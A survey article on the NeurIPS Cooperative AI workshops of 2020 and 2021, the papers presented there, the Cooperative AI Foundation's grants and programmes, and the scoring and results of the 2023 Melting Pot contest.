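# The Cooperative AI workshops and contests at NeurIPS, 2020 to 2026

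## The first workshop, 2020: proposing a field

Cooperative AI is research on building AI that helps machines and people improve their joint welfare. Its proponents presented it to machine-learning researchers as a distinct field through workshops at the NeurIPS conference in 2020 and 2021, and two contests there, Melting Pot in 2023 and Concordia in 2024. The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF), a charity that funds such research, co-organised both contests.

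NeurIPS, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, is among the largest annual meetings in machine learning. Its main track publishes full, peer-reviewed papers in the conference proceedings. Workshops are less formal and consist of a day or so of talks and posters on a theme that a group of researchers has proposed. According to NeurIPS's *Cooperative AI* (2020), the official programme of the first workshop, the organisers invited papers of up to eight pages and reviewed them double-blind, with names hidden on both sides. They posted the accepted papers as "non-archival" reports, so authors could publish the same work elsewhere. Acceptance to a workshop is therefore weaker evidence of a paper's quality than acceptance to the main track. In the competition track, where the later contests ran, organisers set a task, teams submit programs, and the organisers score them all on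 the same tests.

Much of the new field's subject matter consists of mixed-motive settings, in which the parties' interests partly agree and partly conflict. The prisoner's dilemma is the standard small example. Two players each choose to cooperate or to defect, and the first number in each cell goes to the player choosing the row:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 1, 1 | −0.5, 1.5 |
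| **Defect** | 1.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

A player scores half a point more by defecting, whatever the other player does. If both defect for this reason, each scores 0, though each could have scored 1 if both had cooperated. In chess, players can't both gain this way, because one side's win is the other's loss.

### The case for a field

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) set out the argument at length. Allan Dafoe, then at Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, wrote the paper for the workshop with seven co-authors at the AI company DeepMind. They argued that machine learning had become famous for success in the wrong sort of game. Chess, Go, two-player poker and StarCraft are games of pure conflict, which are convenient for research because they have well-defined solutions, but useless for learning to cooperate. Such games are also rare. If two players have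 two options each and only the ranking of outcomes matters, there are 144 distinct games, and in the great majority the players have some interest in common.

Dafoe and colleagues counted citations to show the imbalance. When machine learning and reinforcement learning papers cited multi-agent work, 10 to 15% of those citations went to studies of pure conflict, compared with 2% for economics and 4% for other multi-agent research. They sorted the papers by keywords such as "chess" and "social dilemma", so the figures are rough. Even in machine learning and reinforcement learning, most of the citations went to other kinds of multi-agent work. Dafoe and colleagues also saw multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment, already turning towards cooperative games.

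Dafoe and colleagues proposed a common conversation more than a new set of techniques. Researchers on multi-agent systems had worked on cooperation for decades, as had economists, biologists and political scientists, and the paper called the field a bet that bringing these discussions together would be productive. It also distinguished the field from AI alignment, the effort to make a machine's goals match what its user intends. Alignment concerns the "vertical" relation between a person and a machine that serves them, while cooperative AI concerns "horizontal" relations among several parties whose wishes all count, and takes those wishes as given. Dafoe and colleagues also saw some urgency, because cooperation rests on inherited norms and protocols, and widely deployed AI systems could lock in bad ones.

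The paper sorts the abilities that cooperation needs into four groups. One is understanding, the ability to take account of what others want, believe and are likely to do. Suppose two researchers are choosing what to work on. One is happy with either of two problems as long as they work together, and the other strongly prefers the first problem. If the flexible researcher doesn't know this, they may end up working apart, which is worse for both. Knowing the colleague's preference is enough to prevent this.

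Often it is not enough, and then communication can help. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters get 1 each if they both go after the stag. A hunter who goes after a hare gets 0 whatever the other does, and one who hunts the stag alone loses 1.2. A hunter who thinks the other is equally likely to do either expects −0.1 from the stag, so two cautious hunters will both choose hares. One of them can change that by saying "stag", which is credible because a hunter who is believed does best by going after the stag. Communication helps less in Chicken, where two drivers head toward each other and each wants the other to swerve, because a driver can pretend not to hear.

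Commitment addresses problems that communication alone cannot solve. In the prisoner's dilemma, a promise to cooperate doesn't help, because the player who makes it still gains by defecting. But if one player can bind herself to cooperate if and only if the other does, the other gets 1 by cooperating and 0 by defecting, and so cooperates. Dafoe and colleagues point to the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact, in which American states pledge their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote if enough other states do the same.

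The last heading, institutions, covers the conventions, norms and formal rules that change the game. Repetition can do this for the prisoner's dilemma. Under a norm such as tit-for-tat (cooperate first, then copy the other player's last move), a player who defects in one round faces defection in the next. Some file-sharing networks change the game more deliberately, by giving limited service to users who share nothing.

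All four abilities can also be used harmfully. Firms that cooperate on prices are colluding, and the paper cites work suggesting that pricing algorithms may come to collude without explicit communication. Online reputation systems help criminals trust one another. Successful cooperation within a group may also harm people outside it. Coercion draws on the same skills even more directly, because understanding a person includes understanding their weak points, and a device that makes promises credible can make threats credible too.

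Dafoe and colleagues answered with the hypothesis that large and widely shared gains in cooperative skill tend to leave people better off overall. They argued that gains in coercive skill should largely cancel out, as when two chess players both train and neither gains an edge, while gains in cooperative skill add up. They also noted that larger cooperative structures, from multicellular organisms to states, have historically tended to outdo smaller and more parasitic ones. But gains in coercive skill cancel out only if they spread widely. If one firm or government gets far ahead, nothing offsets its advantage, and Dafoe and colleagues left open when the harm to outsiders outweighs the benefit.

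### The day and its speakers

The workshop took place entirely online on Saturday 12 December 2020. It had nine organisers. NeurIPS's schedule lists Thore Graepel, Yoram Bachrach and Kate Larson at DeepMind (Larson was also at the University of Waterloo), Dafoe at Oxford, Gillian Hadfield at the University of Toronto, Sarit Kraus at Bar-Ilan University and Eric Horvitz at Microsoft. The other two were Dario Amodei and Vincent Conitzer. Speakers recorded their talks in advance, and the live part of the day consisted of questions, closing remarks and a poster session in GatherTown, a virtual meeting space.

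Two of the five keynote speakers came from outside computing. James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, distinguished the problem of reaching a good outcome under given rules from that of designing better rules. He thought it was fairly clear how AI could help with the first but much less clear how it could help with the second, and asked whether there could be "an AI of constitutional design". Hadfield, a professor of law, argued that preferences, reciprocity and two-sided commitments cannot by themselves explain human cooperation, which also depends on third parties who punish rule-breakers. She concluded that training environments for AI should include such enforcement so that agents can learn to take part in it.

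The computer scientists' talks were closer to working systems. Peter Stone of the University of Texas at Austin spoke on ad hoc teamwork, in which an agent must work with teammates it has never met, without any prior agreement. Kraus described software that assists human operators, such as specialists who supervise treatment in patients' homes. William Isaac of DeepMind discussed whether cooperation could make AI and society fairer.

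The Cooperative AI website lists twenty accepted papers besides the four that received spotlight talks, and they cover a wider range of topics than the agenda suggests. Several are about how a machine should infer one person's goals, which Dafoe and colleagues had placed largely outside the field. Others are about voting rules, bridge bidding and the mathematics of equilibria.

### Dividing the work in a kitchen

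In *Too many cooks*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020) studied partners who share one goal and cannot talk. Their simulated cooks move around a small grid, chop tomatoes and lettuce, and carry the finished dish to a delivery square, as in the video game *Overcooked*. The cooks sometimes do best to split the work, and when a counter divides the kitchen, one has to pass food across to the other.

Under the authors' method, Bayesian Delegation, each cook keeps a probability for every possible allocation of cooks to sub-tasks. With two cooks and two sub-tasks there are four allocations: two in which they split up and two in which they work on the same thing. The starting probabilities favour allocations that take less time to finish. After each move the cook updates them by Bayes' rule:

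P(allocation | moves so far) ∝ P(allocation) × P(moves so far | allocation)

The last term is high when the observed moves were efficient steps towards the sub-tasks in that allocation. The cook then plans its next move based on the most probable allocation.

Over nine combinations of kitchen and recipe, pairs using the method needed 35.3 steps on average. Pairs that never updated their starting probabilities needed 37.6. Pairs that did update but began with all allocations equally likely needed 50.4, and pairs that could not share a sub-task, or ignored each other, needed about 71. The standard errors were around 1.5 steps, so the method's lead over pairs that never updated is slight. For two cooks, most of the benefit came from sensible first guesses and little from watching the partner. Watching mattered more in teams of three, which needed 34.5 steps with the method and 41.3 when they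 never updated.

Wang and colleagues also teamed cooks of different types that had no experience of each other. This tests zero-shot generalisation, which means performing well with partners or in situations never met during development. In these teams, Bayesian Delegation averaged 48.3 steps, about the same as the 48.8 for the version with equal starting probabilities. Of the five methods, Bayesian Delegation came closest to the judgements of 45 human observers, who watched six scenes and rated what each cook was probably trying to do. Performance with unfamiliar partners later became central to the Melting Pot and Concordia contests.

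### Alliances without words

*Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (Gray, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) is about Diplomacy, a game whose players, unlike the cooks, have conflicting interests. Seven players fight over a map of Europe with 34 supply centres, and whoever controls 18 wins. Everyone moves at once, and a unit can support another player's attack, so success almost always requires allies. In the "no-press" version, players cannot talk and can signal only through their moves.

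The team at Facebook first trained a network to imitate human players, using 46,148 games from an online site. On each turn, their program, SearchBot, took the moves the network predicted were most likely for each player and searched for an equilibrium among them by regret matching. This procedure adds up how much better each candidate move would have scored than the current mix of moves, and shifts probability towards moves with positive totals. In two-player zero-sum games such as heads-up poker, it provably converges to an equilibrium in which neither side can gain by changing strategy. That guarantee doesn't hold with seven players, so the team had to test the method by having SearchBot play.

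In 116 anonymous games against people, SearchBot scored 26.6%, compared with 14.3% for an average player, and ranked 17th of 901 players on the site. Two leading human players each tried to exploit the program by playing repeatedly against six copies of it. They averaged 5.7%, down from 39.1% against an earlier program. Two years later Facebook, by then renamed Meta, presented Cicero, which played the full game and negotiated with people in ordinary language.

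The result is harder to interpret as evidence about cooperation. Scores in Diplomacy always add up to the same total, so an alliance gains only what the other players lose, which is close to the exclusion that Dafoe and colleagues had warned about. SearchBot's score shows skill at getting ahead amid shifting alliances and does not measure joint welfare.

### Letting an agent play for you

The workshop included an experiment on people that involved a true public good. In *Delegation to autonomous agents promotes cooperation in collective-risk dilemmas*, Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues (2021) put participants in groups of six and gave each 40 units of money. In each of ten rounds, a player paid 0, 2 or 4 units into a common pot. If the pot reached 120, everyone kept what they had left; if not, there was a 90% chance that they all lost it. The group would reach exactly 120 if everyone paid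 two units a round, but each player would rather the others paid.

When people played for themselves, 66.7% of groups reached the target. In a second version, each participant instead chose one of five simple programs to play the whole game. Three of these each always paid the same amount, one paid when the others had given little, and one paid when they had given a lot. With these programs, 87% of groups reached the target, and 87.5% did when participants set the program's rules themselves. The study attributes the improvement to the fact that participants cannot change a program once they have chosen it, so nobody can react in anger or fear halfway through. This makes the program a commitment device of the sort the agenda paper had called for. Most participants nonetheless said they would rather play for themselves next time.

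The percentages are based on few groups (8 of 12, 13 of 15 and 7 of 8). Simply having programs in the group did not seem to help either. The journal version, *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2022), reported a success rate of 68.8% for groups of three people and three programs, about the same as for people alone. In the mixed groups that failed, 80% of the human players believed that the humans had paid more, although the programs had paid very slightly more.

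A larger study, *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2025), has since complicated the finding. It tested 460 people in groups of four, with a target of 80 and a 50% risk of loss. People with delegates again contributed more often. When players could choose among three amounts, groups with and without delegates did not differ significantly in how often they reached the target. But with five amounts, 91% of the groups without delegates reached it, significantly more than the groups with them. Delegation seems to make people more willing to contribute but unable to adjust when the pot is running short or has more than enough.

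### Honesty towards a shared machine

*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) addresses Fearon's harder problem, designing the rules. In an assistance game, a machine helps a person whose goals it has to work out, for example by watching the person do the task. A single person has no reason to mislead the machine, but when it helps several people it must compromise, and each can pull the compromise their way by exaggerating. If the machine aims for the average of two demonstrations and one person shows it 10, a second person who wants 20 can get it by showing 30.

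No averaging rule removes the temptation to lie. Allan Gibbard proved in 1978 that a procedure immune to such manipulation must leave the choice to one person, restrict it to two outcomes, or pick at random among procedures of those kinds. Fickinger and colleagues showed that a computer can quickly find the best lie for a common family of learning methods, so the difficulty of the calculation does not protect those methods from manipulation.

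Their remedy is to have the machine learn from work that matters to the people doing it, so that someone who exaggerates does their own job badly and suffers the consequences. The parameter β is the weight a person puts on the direct results of their own work, relative to the results of what the machine does afterwards. In an example with three voters and three options, a third of possible preferences give a reason to vote strategically when β is 0, and a ninth when β is 1. If rewards are whole numbers no greater than M, being honest is always the best choice once β exceeds M.

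That condition is hard to meet. In the paper's grid-world simulation, the strategic person became honest only when β passed 100, meaning they cared more than a hundred times as much about the demonstration as about anything the machine did afterwards. The protection is therefore weakest where the machine's decision matters most to the people it serves. Fickinger and colleagues described the general problem of preventing manipulation as open.

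## The second workshop, 2021, and the institutions that followed

On 4 May 2021, less than five months after the first workshop, six of its nine organisers (Dafoe, Bachrach, Hadfield, Horvitz, Larson and Graepel) published a commentary in *Nature* entitled "Cooperative AI: machines must learn to find common ground". According to the University of Waterloo's *Kate Larson and her colleagues publish commentary in Nature* (2021), they argued that AI assistants and recommendation algorithms deal with billions of people every day but have little understanding of them. Such systems lack what the authors called cooperative intelligence, the ability to pursue one's own goals while also benefiting society, in many settings and with many kinds of partner. The six thought this ability was unlikely to emerge as a by-product of other AI research. If it did, the case for a separate field would be much weaker.

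The commentary also announced the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF), which began with a $15 million commitment from the Center on Emerging Risk Research, a Swiss nonprofit concerned with the quality of life of future generations. The funder is now called Macroscopic Ventures, according to the *Cooperative AI Foundation* entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists. CAIF named five prospective trustees in 2021, four of whom (Dafoe, Horvitz, Hadfield and Amodei) had organised the first workshop.

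### A new group of organisers

The second workshop took place online on 14 December 2021. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Workshops* (2021) lists five organisers, none of whom had organised the first: Edward Hughes and Kalesha Bullard of DeepMind, Natasha Jaques of Google Brain and Berkeley, Noam Brown of Facebook, and Jakob Foerster, who was starting a laboratory at Oxford. Most were earlier in their careers than the first organisers, but they already knew the field. Hughes had co-written the 2020 agenda paper, Jaques had chaired the first workshop's question sessions, and Brown had worked on the Diplomacy program SearchBot.

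CAIF and DeepMind sponsored the workshop. To attract newcomers, the organisers let researchers with less than three years of doctoral study ask for a senior mentor, who would comment on their methods and draft (Cooperative AI workshop, 2021, call for papers). If mentors ran short, people from underrepresented groups had priority.

The organisers chose two themes: how to give AI systems an incentive to cooperate, and how the systems can coordinate once they have one. Suppose two self-driving cars from different companies reach a narrow bridge from opposite ends. If each saves time by pushing ahead, both may drive on and block the bridge. A fine for pushing ahead could solve this incentive problem. But even if both cars are programmed to cooperate, they may both wait or both start at once, because nothing settles which should go first. A fine doesn't help here, so the cars need a convention,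 such as giving way to whichever is driving uphill.

Besides the four prize-winning papers, the foundation's page lists 31 accepted ones, on subjects including bargaining, robots that repair broken trust, and mobile phone networks. The three described below deal with obstacles to cooperation: unfamiliar partners, conflicting ideas of fairness, and partners who may be enemies.

### Practising with varied partners

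*Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2021) addressed the second theme, using another kitchen game based on *Overcooked*. Two players cook onion soup and share the reward for each bowl they serve. The researchers aimed to train an agent that could play with people it had never met, without using any data from human players.

An agent can easily learn the game by practising with a copy of itself, but the pair tends to develop habits that other players don't share. Some agents trained this way use only one pot. If a human partner fills the other pots, such an agent stands idle, waiting for soup from its usual one.

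Zhao and colleagues therefore first trained a group of practice partners and rewarded them for behaving in varied ways. For each situation in the game, they averaged the probabilities that the group's members gave to each action. Each member then received the usual reward for soup plus a bonus:

bonus = −α × log(average probability of the action taken)

The constant α sets how much weight variety gets. If all five members of a group always take the same action, its average probability is 1 and the bonus is 0. If one member always takes it and the other four never do, the average probability is 0.2 and the bonus is about 1.6α. A member can therefore earn the bonus by acting less predictably or by acting differently from the others. The final agent trains with members of this group and meets those it works with badly more often, because otherwise it could raise its average score by concentrating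 on the easy partners.

In tests with a program that imitated human players, the resulting agent scored higher than agents trained with five other methods in all five kitchens. Zhao and colleagues then recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Averaged over the kitchens, people scored higher with this agent than with agents from four rival methods, and about as high as with another person. The scores for two of the rival methods came from an earlier study, so those comparisons are less direct.

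The method depends on the practice group having a member that behaves roughly like the eventual human partner. Some of the variety was just odd behavior, such as a cook throwing an onion into a random spot. The players also had identical interests, so they never had to decide how to divide a gain.

### When fair agents disagree

*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) is about developers who train their systems separately, so that the systems meet only after release. Two companies might do this with software that negotiates for them. Several deals may be Pareto-optimal, which means that no alternative would make one side better off without making the other worse off. If the two sides prefer different Pareto-optimal deals, they face a bargaining problem.

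A small example is the game Bach or Stravinsky. Two people want to go to a concert together but have different tastes, and both get 0 if they go to different concerts. In the symmetric version, whoever gets their favourite scores 3 and the other scores 2. They can settle the matter fairly by tossing a coin that both can see. Stastny and colleagues changed the payoffs so that the two players' positions were no longer alike:

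| Outcome | First player | Second player | Total | Lower payoff | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose Bach | 4 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Both choose Stravinsky | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Coin toss (on average) | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |

There are now at least three reasonable standards of fairness. A utilitarian maximises the total and chooses Bach. An egalitarian maximises the lower payoff and chooses Stravinsky. A third standard, named after the mathematician John Nash, is to maximise the product of the payoffs, which leads to the coin toss. All three are impartial, meaning that the result would be the same if the players swapped places. But if the first player follows the utilitarian standard and the second the egalitarian one, they go to different concerts and both get 0.

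Impartiality rules out some demands. No impartial standard favours payoffs of 1 and 11 over payoffs of 15 and 10, so a player who insists on 1 and 11 is being selfish. In the concert game, though, each player can sincerely want a fair outcome and still contribute to the failure.

Stastny and colleagues tested whether learning agents run into this problem. One of their two training methods was a form of tit-for-tat, in which the developer chooses a standard of fairness and the agent learns how both players should behave under it. The agent also learns how to punish its partner, and does so if the partner departs from that behaviour. The other method has no explicit standard, but makes each agent account for how its actions will affect what its partner learns.

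In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, separately trained agents usually cooperated, because mutual cooperation was the only outcome either would have considered fair. In the games with several fair outcomes, separately trained agents did slightly worse than agents trained together, even when they shared a standard of fairness, and usually much worse when their standards differed.

One of these games shows how the breakdown happens. A red agent and a blue agent move around a grid collecting coins. They can collect some coins only by stepping on them together, which produces the highest total but benefits one agent more than the other. Each agent can also collect coins of its own colour alone. Under the utilitarian standard, the agents should always take the shared coins, but under a standard that penalises inequality, the agent that gains less should sometimes take a coin alone as compensation.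 A utilitarian tit-for-tat agent treats this as cheating and punishes it.

Scores in this game run from 0, for a complete breakdown, to 1, for an outcome ideal by one of the two standards. Two utilitarian agents scored 0.82, and two agents averse to inequality scored 0.95. With a utilitarian as the first player and an inequality-averse agent as the second, the score fell to 0.12. When they swapped places, it was 0.92, probably because the agent that gained less was now the utilitarian, which did not seek compensation. If so, a difference in principles does damage only when it leads to different behaviour in the positions the agents actually occupy.

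As a remedy, Stastny and colleagues gave the tit-for-tat agent a list of acceptable standards instead of one. When its partner does something unexpected, the agent checks whether another standard on the list would explain it. If so, the agent picks again at random from the list. It punishes only behaviour that none of the standards would explain. The mixed pair's score rose from 0.12 to 0.91 when the first player accepted both standards, and to 0.69 when only the second player did.

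A flexible agent, which accepts either standard, will end up following its partner's if the partner accepts only one. A developer who expects to meet flexible agents can therefore gain by building an inflexible one, but if both developers do this, cooperation breaks down again. The choice has the same structure as Chicken, where each driver wants the other to swerve. Stastny and colleagues also assumed that each agent knows exactly what its partner wants. Real negotiators often have reason to hide what they want, as the people in Fickinger and colleagues' assistance games did.

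### Cooperating when a partner may be an enemy

Before agents can agree on terms, they may need to find out who is worth cooperating with. Kopparapu, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Hidden Agenda*, using a game similar to *Among Us*, a video game in which a crew must identify an impostor. They built it with software from Melting Pot, the test suite used in the 2023 contest.

Four crewmates collect fuel for their ship, while one impostor tries to freeze them with a short-range beam. Only the impostor knows everyone's role. At regular intervals, or when a crewmate witnesses an attack, all the players move to a room to vote. They cannot talk, but they can see one another's votes and change their own over 25 time steps. A player who gets at least half of the final votes goes to jail. The crew wins by delivering enough fuel or jailing the impostor, and the impostor wins if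 all but one of the crew are frozen or jailed.

With a standard learning method, the impostor came to dominate in all ten training runs. Kopparapu and colleagues then used the players' true roles, during training only, to help evaluate the agents' choices, and gave each agent the extra task of predicting who the impostor was. In ten runs with this modified method, the impostor dominated in five, the crew won mainly by voting in three, and the crew won mainly by delivering fuel in two. The crew did well in the runs where crewmates learned early to identify the impostor.

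In the runs that the crew won by delivering fuel, crewmates also tended to work in pairs, and partners usually voted alike. Human players of *Among Us* use a similar buddy system, because a partner can report an attack. The analysis grouped players by how close together they stayed, so it would always find a closest pair, but that pair would not necessarily vote alike.

The same five agents played together throughout training, always in the same roles, so the crew may have learned the habits of one impostor. The study did not test them against a different impostor.

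### From workshops to standing programmes

There seems to have been no third NeurIPS workshop called Cooperative AI. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Events* lists workshops only for 2020 and 2021, followed by the two contests and four summer schools. It does not list every NeurIPS workshop, so others may have run one on the same subject under a different title. A separate series with a related name, "Evolutionary Dynamics in social, cooperative and hybrid AI" (EDAI, 2025), held its third workshop in Bologna, after earlier ones in Kraków and Santiago de Compostela.

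CAIF meanwhile began making longer-term commitments. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcements*, its first major grant was $500,000 for the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab (FOCAL) at Carnegie Mellon University. The foundation's own funder added $3 million. Vincent Conitzer, an organiser of the 2020 workshop, leads the lab. The foundation also promised $200,000 for a researcher to join Foerster's new group at Oxford, the Foerster Lab for AI Research (FLAIR).

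Eight of the twelve grants that the Cooperative AI Foundation listed in December 2024 went to teams that included an organiser, invited speaker or author from one of the workshops. Jaques and a colleague, for example, received $450,000 to study cooperation and negotiation in language models, and two 2021 speakers, Ariel Procaccia and Dorsa Sadigh, led or shared grants. The workshops therefore had a lasting effect on who worked together and who got funding. This overlap also shows how heavily the field relied on one funder and a fairly small circle of researchers.

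The educational programmes reached more people. Tilli (2025) reported in *Introducing CAIF's Impact Report* that the foundation had chosen 16 doctoral fellows from 150 applicants in 2024 and awarded new grants worth £657,000. Among those who attended that year's summer school, 74% said it had made them more motivated to pursue a career in cooperative AI. However, people who apply to such a school are already interested in the field, and the figure does not show how many went on to work in it. Tilli, who worked for the foundation, acknowledged that it was too early to judge the long-term effect of many of the grants.

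Growth has been uneven. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Summer School 2025* (2025) reported more than 65 participants at Marlow in England, while the foundation's *‘Cooperative AI Summer School 2026’ Event Recap* (2026) reported 45 in Toronto. The foundation's seminar programme lists seven talks between January and May 2022, then none until June 2025, and roughly one a month since. The organisation has continued to expand. Its *Blog* recorded the end of its first African fellowship in June 2026 and the appointment of its first chief executive that September.

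In June 2026 the Cooperative AI Foundation and new financial partners offered up to $10 million for research on the risks that arise when AI agents from many organisations interact (*$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA*, 2026). Schmidt Sciences is a philanthropic organisation, and ARIA, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, is a British government funder. Each grant could be up to $1 million, and the partners expected to announce the recipients in autumn 2026. They asked for realistic test environments, studies of how networks of agents fail, stress tests of identity and reputation systems, and ways to monitor large populations of agents.

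### A new field or a new name?

Much of this work existed before anyone called it Cooperative AI. *Workshop* (Graepel, Amodei and colleagues, 2020), the announcement of the first meeting, invited papers on negotiation, trust, reputation and team formation, which researchers on multi-agent systems had studied for decades. Two of the panellists at that meeting, Jeffrey Rosenschein and Michael Wooldridge, came from that field. Stastny and colleagues acknowledged that their flexible agents resembled methods that Rosenschein and Michael Genesereth had proposed in 1988 and Craig Boutilier in 1999. They also cited a 2011 international competition for negotiating agents, so the idea of a contest had a precedent too.

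But Stastny and colleagues also found that earlier work had paid little attention to bargaining between agents that had learned separately. Such bargaining matters more as companies release agents they have trained independently. The new name drew attention to these questions even where the techniques were old.

Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, made a more theoretical case for new work. In their example, two agents jointly provide a service, and each chooses the quality of its part, from 0 to 7. Each agent's score is the lower of the two qualities, plus a bonus of 4 for the agent that chose the lower quality, or 2 each if they chose the same. If both choose 7, each scores 9. An agent that drops to 6 scores 10, which gives the other a reason to drop to 5, and so on. The only equilibrium is for both to choose 0, which gives them 2 each. Conitzer and Oesterheld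 concluded that agents can produce a terrible result together even if each one's goals are almost perfectly aligned with human wishes.

The game is an old one that economists call the Traveler's Dilemma, but Conitzer and Oesterheld considered the range of possible remedies new. Unlike people, software agents can face exact copies of themselves or read one another's code. In a prisoner's dilemma, for example, a program could cooperate outright 1% of the time and otherwise simulate its opponent and copy the result. Two such programs always cooperate, and neither developer gains by submitting a different program. Some of the mathematics dates from the 1980s, but AI gives it a practical use. Conitzer and Oesterheld's adoption of the name is weaker evidence that the field had spread, because CAIF funds their laboratory.

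Dafoe and colleagues had warned in 2020 that without a precise scope, "Cooperative AI" could become hard to distinguish from related ideas such as aligned or trustworthy AI. The 2021 programme did little to prevent this, since it included papers on assigning reviewers fairly and on making reward functions easier to interpret.

By 2026 the workshops' questions had attracted new funding from some of the field's main supporters, partly under the name "AI safety", which the workshops had not chosen. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* sets out the joint funding call in full, and Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) announced the same fund. Both titles refer to AI safety, though the call also cites the *Nature* commentary on the benefits of cooperation.

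## The Melting Pot contest, 2023: scoring cooperation between trained agents

In most of the workshop papers, researchers tested cooperation in games they chose themselves, such as a shared kitchen, a coin-collecting grid or a spaceship with an impostor, so readers could not tell from the results which methods produced the best cooperation. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) argued in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* that the lack of a widely accepted test was holding back multi-agent reinforcement learning, and built a suite of games to supply one. Earlier contests had covered negotiation, bargaining and ad hoc teamwork separately. But Trivedi, Khan and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Melting Pot Contest* that researchers still had no general way to compare how well learning agents cooperate in mixed-motive settings across different games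 and partners.

Researchers from the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF), the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Google DeepMind organised a contest at NeurIPS 2023 to fill this gap. Three of its four advisers (Conitzer, Foerster and Jaques) had organised one of the workshops. CAIF gave MIT $134,175 for the project. AIcrowd (2023), the platform that hosted the contest, advertised prizes of $5,000, $3,000 and $2,000. CAIF (*Melting Pot Contest 2023*, 2023) also promised up to $50,000 in computing credits and $10,000 in travel grants to support people from underrepresented groups.

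### How the test worked

Melting Pot separates a game's environment from the agents in it. The substrate is the environment and its rules, including the map, the objects and how they move. The focal agents are the contestant's own, and the background population is the other agents, supplied by the organisers. A scenario is a substrate combined with a particular background population.

Contestants could practise in the substrates as much as they liked and train their agents by any method. For each substrate they submitted a population of agents, which could be copies of a single program. The testing software filled some places in a scenario from this population and the rest from the background population. Agents saw only the part of the map around them and could not send messages, so they had to judge unfamiliar agents by their actions.

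The organisers trained the background agents by rewarding particular kinds of behaviour, then used short scripts to switch between these behaviours. One agent cleans a polluted river only when it sees others cleaning.

Leibo and colleagues used the example of a self-driving car company to explain why agents should be tested in different mixtures. The company doesn't know whether its cars will be rare or will dominate the roads, and a driving style that is harmless in one car may cause chaos in thousands. Melting Pot therefore tests agents in resident mode, where focal agents are the majority, and in visitor mode, where they are the minority. Residents have to keep cooperating with each other when strangers arrive, while visitors often have to work out and follow the local customs.

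From the end of August, teams in the contest could test their agents on 22 public scenarios. They then had ten days to see their scores on 12 hidden scenarios and adjust their agents. For the final, each team chose up to three of its submissions, and the organisers ran them 80 times on each of 51 held-out scenarios, including the 12 on which teams had already seen their scores.

### Four games

The organisers chose four games from more than fifty in the suite. In Clean Up, seven players earn a point for each apple they eat. Apples stop growing if a nearby river becomes too dirty, but a player has to leave the orchard to clean it, so each earns more if the others do the cleaning.

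Allelopathic Harvest has sixteen players and three colours of berry. Each colour ripens faster the more of the field it covers, so everyone gains if they all plant the same one. But half the players earn 2 points for a red berry and 1 for any other, while the other half get the extra point for green instead. The players face a larger version of the Bach or Stravinsky problem, and each is also tempted to eat while others plant.

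Prisoner's Dilemma in the Matrix has eight players, who collect green items for cooperation and red ones for defection. When two players interact, each one's probability of cooperating is the fraction of its items that are green. If both cooperate, they each get 3 points, and if both defect, they each get 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0.

In Territory: Rooms, nine players start in separate rooms and earn rewards from walls painted in their own colour. They have a beam that permanently removes any wall or player it hits twice. The players can easily divide the territory peacefully at the start, but one who invades a neighbour may gain more of it, at the risk of starting a wider conflict.

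### What the score counted

The basic measure was the average return per focal agent:

average focal return = (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₘ) / m

Here m is the number of focal agents in the scenario, and each R is the total reward that one of them can expect to collect in a game. The background agents' rewards do not enter the calculation. Because the games pay out on different scales, the organisers then converted the result into a normalised score:

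score = (entry's return − worst baseline's return) / (best baseline's return − worst baseline's return)

The worst baseline therefore scores 0, the best scores 1, and any entry that beats the best baseline scores above 1. Under AIcrowd's rules, these scores were averaged over the scenarios of each game, then over the four games.

Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues produced the baselines for *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) by training agents with three standard learning methods. They had not tuned the methods carefully and described the results as a rough guide to what such methods could do. They also trained "exploiters" directly on the test scenarios to give a rough upper limit, but in one Clean Up scenario the exploiter did no better than an agent acting at random. A score above 1 therefore does not prove excellent play.

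Agapiou and colleagues had also tried training agents to maximise the group's average reward instead of their own. When tested with unfamiliar partners, these agents did worse overall, though in Clean Up they were the only ones to do significantly better than random.

Leaving out the background agents was deliberate. Agapiou and colleagues explained that the total reward of all players could not be used as a measure for the whole suite because it is always zero in games of pure conflict. They suggested background agents' returns as a secondary measure, which could reveal harm to outsiders. But none of the contest's four games involves pure conflict, so total reward would have been meaningful there. Trivedi and colleagues defined social welfare as the sum of everyone's returns and chose scenarios in which an agent could achieve its goals while promoting social welfare. But the ranking did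 not require agents to promote it.

### The winners and their methods

The Cooperative AI Foundation counted 672 submissions from 117 teams. Trivedi and colleagues reported that 73 teams submitted agents in the development phase and 23 reached the final, where eight scored above the best baseline. Some of the eight trained their agents by reinforcement learning, with extra rewards for useful behaviour, but the winning team, Marlshmallows, wrote separate rules by hand for each game.

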